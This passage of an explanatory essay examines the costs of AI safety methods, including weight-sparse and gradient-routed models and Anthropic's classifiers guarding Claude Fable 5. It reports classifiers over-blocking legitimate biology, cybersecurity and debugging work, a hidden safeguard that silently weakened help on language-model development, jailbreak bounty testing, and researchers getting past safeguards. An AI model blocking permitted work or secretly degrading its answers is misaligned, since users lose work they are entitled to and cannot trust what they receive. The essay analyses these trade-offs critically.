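A more drastic approach is to remove most of the connections between neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

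The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could without hurting the network's performance on it. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error.

Some circuits were small enough to understand completely. One circuit, with nine connections, closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects the opening mark, another identifies whether it is single or double, and a later component copies that information to the end of the text.

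Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting the error correctly is much stronger evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a quick look at the text that most activates a neuron would be.

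However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability. By Leike's measure, that is a tax of 9,900% to 99,900%. They never claimed that the design needed little computing, and wrote that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They hoped to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to pretrain. If the ratio stayed the same, a sparse equivalent would take 364,000 to 3.64 million petaflop/s-days.

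The researchers also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, although adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed made the models both more capable and easier to interpret. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) described the same two limits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could explain many of the nonzero weights individually, but it studied only one of OpenAI's existing sparse models and a small model trained on children's stories.

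A sparse model may be more useful for studying an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to match an ordinary model they had already trained, along with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. They changed the sparse model's record of which kind of quotation mark had opened the text, then used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close with the other kind. They suggest doing this for a narrow subject such as deception or refusal. The released model would then lose no performance, and the developer's only added expense would be the research.

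### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight, so knowledge of a subject such as virology ends up scattered through the network. Gradient routing lets the developer decide which weights learn from which examples. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tested it on a model with 28 million parameters that learned from children's stories. They added neurons, directed learning from stories about forests and trees towards those neurons, and deleted them after training.

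When the researchers labelled only some of the forest stories, routing removed the subject better than filtering did. They call the likely reason absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also help predict unlabelled ones, which leaves the rest of the network less to learn from those stories. But routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the effect grew as more text was routed.

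In a model with 700 million parameters, researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to reserved neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on text from the WMDP biology forget set and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at first the deletion harmed general ability more than its target. The researchers repaired the model with a little ordinary training, then tried to restore the biology knowledge with two examples. The error was then 0.18 above its original level on the biology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

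### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a less disruptive version, selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) for biology.

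| Training text | Weights used to make the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |

The procedure in the last row trains the network to work without the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero at the end. In this experiment, the researchers treated 90% of the text on other subjects as unlabelled.

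The finished model predicted general text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% less computing (the paper also gives the figure as 6%). The penalty is larger when measured against the filtered models, which used the computing saved on biology to train on other subjects and predicted general text better than the ordinary model. In a separate experiment to remove Spanish from a bilingual model with 64 million parameters, the masked model's English was only about as good as a filtered model's four fifths of the way through training.

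In return, the removal was thorough. At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse at biology than the filtered ones. Its error returned to the ordinary model's level after 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology. A strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, took the same number of tokens to undo, while the unlearning method RMU took 13 million.

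The main attraction is tolerance of mislabelled data. In the bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it:

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage from masking also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Real mistakes may be harder to absorb than these artificial ones, because a classifier tends to miss the same unusual kinds of document, so the reserved weights might never be trained on a labelled example of them. The Wikipedia experiment did use a real classifier, which is reassuring, but its model was too small for a meaningful score on WMDP, so the researchers could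 measure only how well it predicted text.

### Larger attempts in 2026

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues reported the largest test of the idea in pretraining, with models of up to 5 billion parameters. They gave each dangerous subject a removable module. In their main experiment, with 800 million parameters, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and, as a stand-in for specialised code, the programming language Lisp. Each module always learned from text on its subject, and the rest of the network learned from that text about half the time. Because a developer can switch each of the four modules on or off, one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Filtering would need a separate run for each.

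The researchers scored the models by compute ratio. A ratio of 0.9 on a subject means the model predicts it as well as an ordinary model 90% of the way through training. In a small test on children's stories, the ratio for general text was 0.94, and it fell to about 0.88 in a related test with 4 to 20 removable topics. With 800 million parameters and realistic data, general performance stayed close to the ordinary model's. When they removed half the labels, the ratio on deleted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, so the modules still removed much more.

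The modular models performed similarly to filtered ones at every size, but the researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above. The 5-billion-parameter model was suspiciously good at virology with its module switched on, which they attribute to their settings. Deletion set larger models back further relative to ordinary ones, but Roland and colleagues note that larger models were still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms. They have not established how to turn such a model into an assistant, and post-training might weaken the separation.

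Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that the method is not applied to any of its production models and "we're not sure it ever will be." No other developer appears to have announced a released model trained with gradient routing. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) reports another experiment, with a similar design that isolates knowledge by its source. The model averaged 56.0% on four general tests, against 55.5% for an ordinary model.

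### Why redesign faces a higher bar

Nobody has tried gradient routing in a model the size of a leading commercial one, so its penalty there could be larger or smaller than 5%. SoLU was tested in a model that was large for its time, with disappointing results for interpretability. The efficiency penalty of weight-sparse models was clear from the start.

The missing test for gradient routing is also unusually hard to run, because a redesign has to be in place before pretraining starts. If it causes trouble months later, the developer can't simply remove it, and a proper paired comparison would require a second pretraining run. By contrast, a developer can train a copy of a finished model to refuse requests, or put a classifier in front of it, and drop either change if the results are poor.

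Even a small percentage increase in the cost of pretraining is a lot of money. A 5% penalty on GPT-3's pretraining would have used about three times as much computing as InstructGPT's reinforcement learning did. On a $100 million run, it would add $5 million, not counting engineering. Elhage and colleagues thought asking companies to spend millions more for a model of equal performance "seems like a tough sell", even if the model were far easier to interpret. Roland and colleagues likewise expect that leading developers may prefer to avoid the added complexity.

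Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They pretrained an ordinary network on filtered data and then added a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each dangerous subject. In their main experiment, this worked about as well as the built-in modules. The modules did better when labels were missing or when several subjects were switched on together, but a developer with good labels could get most of the benefit without redesigning the network.

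Some of the researchers behind gradient routing have now applied it to post-training. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) freeze a pretrained model, add two sets of neurons, and direct what is learned from detected cheating into one set, which they later delete. They have tested this on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, both larger than any in the pretraining experiments. The method addresses unwanted behavior learned in post-training and can't remove virology knowledge already in the model, but a developer can test it without paying for another pretraining run.

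## Classifiers that guard a deployed model

A developer must commit to gradient routing before pretraining begins, but can put a classifier in front of a finished model and retrain, loosen or disable the classifier at any time. That is one reason Anthropic prefers classifiers to data filtering as protection against weapons misuse. Between February 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic reduced the extra computing its classifiers needed from 23.7% to about 1%, and reduced needless refusals too. Five months later, it released a model whose classifiers diverted most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model.

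### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company builds these systems. As in Constitutional AI, the researchers start from a written list of principles, but this list defines which content the system should allow and which it should block. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then writes many artificial requests and answers for each kind of content. The researchers add variety by translating these examples and rewriting them in the style of known attacks.

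They train two classifiers on the results, one to check the user's request and one to check the model's answer as the model produces it. To limit false positives, they also train both on harmless requests from a contractor. To block a new subject or unblock an old one, they edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers, while the guarded model stays the same.

The first prototype protected a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic gave outside testers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get the model to answer all ten. In two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power, and Anthropic acknowledged that such a system might not be practical to deploy.

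Anthropic tested an improved version with 10,000 artificial attack prompts. The classifiers cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. Anthropic called this "only minimal additional cost". That description is hard to justify for the computing, since Leike had guessed that even a 10% overhead might be prohibitive in a competitive market. A year later, Anthropic researchers wrote that the added refusals and computing had limited how far the company could deploy the system.

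Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of only 5,000. The rise was not statistically significant, but if the true increase is the same, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 more of them.

### How the second generation saved computing

The first system judged each answer without seeing the question, and some answers look harmful only when read with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. Testers found serious failures less than half as often per attempt, but the new classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair.

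To save computing, the researchers split the work into two stages. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger and more accurate classifier, which makes the decision. The average computing per exchange is then:

average = first check + share passed on × second check

In the first version, the small classifier needed about a third as much computing as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of computing per exchange, the two-stage system uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half as much. A false alarm in the first stage leads only to a second check, so the researchers can make that stage very sensitive without causing many refusals. With newer models and more efficient software, the whole system used 5.4 times less computing than the single large classifier.

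By this calculation, the first check accounts for about 77% of the remaining computing, so it was the obvious thing to replace. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the guarded model computes anyway while it reads and writes:

score at token t = w · a(t) + b

Here a(t) is the list of activations at token t, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The logistic function turns the score into a probability that the exchange is harmful. In training, the researchers average the scores over a sliding window of tokens, so that one odd word does not get a whole answer flagged as harmful. Suppose four successive tokens score −4, −4, 6 and −4. The third score alone would give a probability of 99.8%, but the average is −1.5, which gives 18%.

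In the finished system, the probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines the probe's output with that of a separate classifier. This uses an eighth of the computing of the two-stage version without probes and less than a fortieth of that of the single large classifier. The figures are reasonably consistent. If the first generation added 23.7%, a classifier that used 50% more computing would add about 36%, and a fortieth of that is 0.9%.

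| System | Effect on refusals | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Too many harmless requests refused | High |
| February 2025 | 0.38 points more refusals | 23.7% |
| January 2026 | 0.05% of traffic flagged | About 1% |

The 1% figure is for Claude Opus 4, a large model. A separate classifier of the same size would add a larger percentage to a smaller model, because the smaller model needs less computing.

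Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless requests during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, an 87% drop from the first generation. Cunningham and colleagues describe the 0.05% more precisely as a flag rate from shadow deployment, in which a classifier runs on real traffic but its verdicts do not affect users. The first-generation figure was the increase in refusals across a sample of conversations. These measures differ slightly, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the difference is unlikely to explain most of it.

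Protection also seems to have improved. Testers found one serious failure in 198,000 attempts against the finished system, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the first-generation design. One failure is too few for a precise rate, and the rewards and questions changed between some of the tests. Still, Canale defines the alignment tax as the overhead of reaching a fixed level of safety, and here the overhead fell while safety seems to have risen.

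These figures describe classifiers with the narrow purpose of blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while letting through college chemistry homework.

### From requests to sessions

A rate of 0.05% means one flagged request in 2,000. People work in sessions of many requests, though, and a single block can interrupt a long task. If each request has the same independent probability p of a block, then for n requests:

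chance of at least one block = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance p of a block is 0.05% per request, a session of 100 requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one block, and a session of 1,000 has a 39% chance. A casual user who asks five questions a day would wait more than a year, on average, for the first block. A programmer whose coding agent makes hundreds of requests in an afternoon could be blocked every week.

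Real blocks are not independent. They cluster in certain subjects, so most users meet fewer than the formula predicts and some meet far more.

### Fable 5 and a much wider job

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which had looser safeguards on cybersecurity, was limited to a small group of security and infrastructure organisations. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (here, collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

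Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. It therefore made Fable fall back for most requests related to biology and chemistry, and said openly that this was too broad.

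Anthropic also reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos. The loss was small for most people, but Anthropic's statement could be true even if no biologist could use the new model for work. If 35 of every 1,000 sessions were about biology and all of them fell back, along with 1% of the other 965, about 45 sessions, or 4.5%, would be affected.

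The session figure is also hard to compare with the rate from January. A 5% session rate works out to the same 0.05% per request if sessions averaged 100 independent requests, but to about 0.26%, five times as much, if they averaged 20.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 did less harm than refusing would have, because Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its general index even with fallback on, four points ahead of Opus 4.8. Customers with general needs therefore had good reason to adopt Fable 5 with its safeguards.

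### Complaints, and a safeguard nobody could see

Users complained about the filters at once. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted that examples of the filters at work were spreading online and said the filters looked "quite sensitive", though it also said Anthropic had the right to use them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the safeguards overeager and not especially precise. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* pointed out how awkward it was for Anthropic to promote the model for drug discovery while rerouting questions about biological and chemical research.

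A fourth set of safeguards caused more anger. Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for the two models that it was limiting Claude's effectiveness on requests about developing leading language models, such as building pretraining systems. Unlike the other safeguards, these gave the user no notice. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage on June 10, linking to a post titled "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know".

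Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologised. In a statement reproduced in the Hacker News thread *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly and cause very few false positives. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

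By Anthropic's count, the hidden version produced fewer false positives, but that count doesn't include the harm that secrecy does to everyone else. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model was weak or a safeguard had weakened it, and neither could anyone comparing models. One person replying to the announcement made this point about testing, and another approved of visible fallbacks because silent changes had made it impossible to benchmark one's own work. Others disliked the new arrangement, including one user who complained of having to stop Claude, switch back to Fable by hand and try again after every fallback.

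Anthropic tightened the cyber classifiers before loosening them. On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

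Anthropic also found that several less capable models could do everything described in the Amazon report. If so, the new classifier prevented very little harm for the false positives it added. But it was part of Anthropic's response to the government, which then lifted the controls. Anthropic may have had little choice about adopting the classifier, so its adoption doesn't show whether the drawbacks were small.

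### Narrowing the safeguards

Some of Fable's false positives were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic later published the four categories it uses for cybersecurity.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
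|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, incident response | Allow |

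Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Their work is in the second row because the request looks the same whether or not the owner has agreed.

On August 6, Anthropic loosened the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained it. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable could now help with lab results, symptoms, biology lessons and more clinical work. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now the newer Opus 5.

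The 85% reduction is relative to a classifier that blocked almost all biology, and it leaves 15 fallbacks for every 100 before the update. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking had become a running joke and that harmless requests had stopped some users' sessions halfway through a task. After the update, one observer still joked that Fable wouldn't explain basic biology.

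Cybersecurity followed in September with Fable 5.1. MacRumors (2026) reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, should see about 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Anthropic also changed which requests it intended to block. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which outsiders are more likely to attack. Users may have noticed an improvement larger than 60% because the classifier was more accurate and the rule was more permissive. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the release as an answer to customers' concerns, which suggests that blocked requests had begun to matter commercially.

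### The same model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so any real difference between their scores comes from the safeguards around them. Such a clean comparison is rare for a leading model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports both models' scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long tasks that models carry out by typing commands. Many of the tasks involve science or engineering, including computational biology.

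| Version | Fable (standard safeguards) | Mythos (looser safeguards) | Tax (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 45% | 3 |
| 5.1 | 55.8% | 60.9% | 5.1 |

A loss of 5.1 points is equivalent to failing three or four more of the 66 tasks every time. Opus 5 scored 52.3%, so Mythos 5.1 led it by 8.6 points and Fable 5.1 by 3.5. On this test, the safeguards removed about three fifths of the new model's lead over Opus 5.

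The size of the loss is uncertain because each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. If the errors are independent, the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to ten points. Comparing the two versions task by task would probably narrow this range. The gap in version 5 is in the same direction, as are the gaps in older scores from jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises the June system card. On an earlier Terminal-Bench, it lists Fable 5 at 84.3% and Mythos 5 at 88%. On a test of ordinary software repairs, it lists them at 95% and 95.5%. The gap is smaller on software repairs, as one would expect if the loss comes from tasks that touch restricted subjects.

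The classifiers fired consistently on Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, a model from an earlier generation. Anthropic intended this loss of capability, but it affects authorised testers as much as criminals.

These comparisons also show that the usual test of over-refusal can miss the problem. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. The model refused none through the developer interface and 0.34% with the instructions used on Claude's website, the lowest rates of any recent Claude model. But Anthropic ran these tests without the production classifiers. The model's refusal training now seems to cause very few needless refusals, and most of the needless blocking on sensitive subjects probably comes from those classifiers.

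### Who is still locked out

By autumn, Anthropic still did not recommend Fable for professional biology or drug development. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the subjects likely to cause a fallback to another model, and warns of high fallback rates even in routine cybersecurity work. Some specialised work on training language models is also blocked.

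The same guidance describes some smaller burdens. The classifiers check everything Claude reads, including files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can cause a fallback. The conversation then stays with the older model unless the user switches back, and if they do, the original request may set off the classifier again. Customers who build on the developer interface have to set up fallbacks themselves. Anthropic also charges for some requests in biology, distillation and language-model development that it blocks before Claude has written anything. It says false positives are rarest in those categories.

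Anthropic loosens some safeguards for professionals after verifying who they are. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved scientists versions of Claude with looser biology safeguards, and its Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work. This resembles the two-model arrangement that the WMDP researchers and O'Brien proposed, but the versions differ in their classifiers instead of their knowledge. Anthropic therefore does not need to train a second model, and it can withdraw access from anyone who abuses it.

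Verification can exclude legitimate users, such as researchers in other countries or students without an established laboratory. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only US companies and individuals in the access programmes could use it, according to MacRumors, and open enrolment for scientists had not begun. Anthropic has given some companies the benefit of the stronger model without direct access by building it into Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs.

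Anthropic has kept the same division for the next version of the model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which it offers to vetted organisations through the verification programmes. It has also expanded the cyber programme so that security teams can apply for advanced capabilities on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and future models.

### OpenAI's version of the problem

OpenAI has had the same difficulty. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. OpenAI offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have agreements with it, after considering their governance, biosafety and security. The Context (2026) describes Anthropic's cyber programme and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as examples of a new industry default, which is to restrict the strongest capabilities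 to people who have verified their identity.

OpenAI's admission doesn't include a rate, so it can't show which company's safeguards block more harmless work. The false-positive rates of DALL·E 3's image classifier (10.4%) and Anthropic's classifier (0.05%) can't be fairly compared, because OpenAI used a special test set and Anthropic used ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. The two classifiers also look for different things.

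Safeguards now affect published test scores across the industry. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score lower on tests of biological skill than older ones from the same family, because developers have added safeguards that refuse risky tasks. The underlying ability has kept rising. Someone who saw only the scores could easily conclude that the models had lost knowledge or were becoming less dangerous.

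### A failed claim or a wider job?

The January 2026 figures are consistent with what happened to Fable, because they were for classifiers that looked for a narrow set of weapons questions. Fable's classifiers covered whole fields, and Anthropic had deliberately enlarged their safety margin. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards still use the two-stage design, with a probe followed by a separate classifier. The claim about how much computing the classifiers need therefore probably still holds, at least roughly, but the 0.05% figure can't be used to predict how often a broader classifier will interrupt people.

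The wider job does not explain every complaint. Anthropic counts debugging as benign, so the July classifier was wrong by the company's own rules each time it blocked debugging. Many of the early biology fallbacks were also unnecessary. In August, Anthropic removed about 85% of them and reported that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic had accepted an imprecise first classifier to release the model sooner, because it estimated that waiting for a better one would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, the company avoided a time-to-deployment tax, but as a result people with questions about biology faced two months of fallbacks.

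Eliminating the classifier's false positives would not unblock the professional work that Fable still blocks. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with similar research can be legitimate and still fall under a rule against dual-use toxicology. Blocking that request applies the rule correctly, so it does not count as a false positive.

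The loss may also grow as models improve. A narrow classifier was enough while Claude could give little practical help with advanced biology. Once Claude could help more, Anthropic widened the classifier and had to block more legitimate work to keep the risk at the same level. In Anthropic's early experiments with human feedback, larger models lost less than small ones, but with classifiers the most capable model has needed the broadest restrictions.
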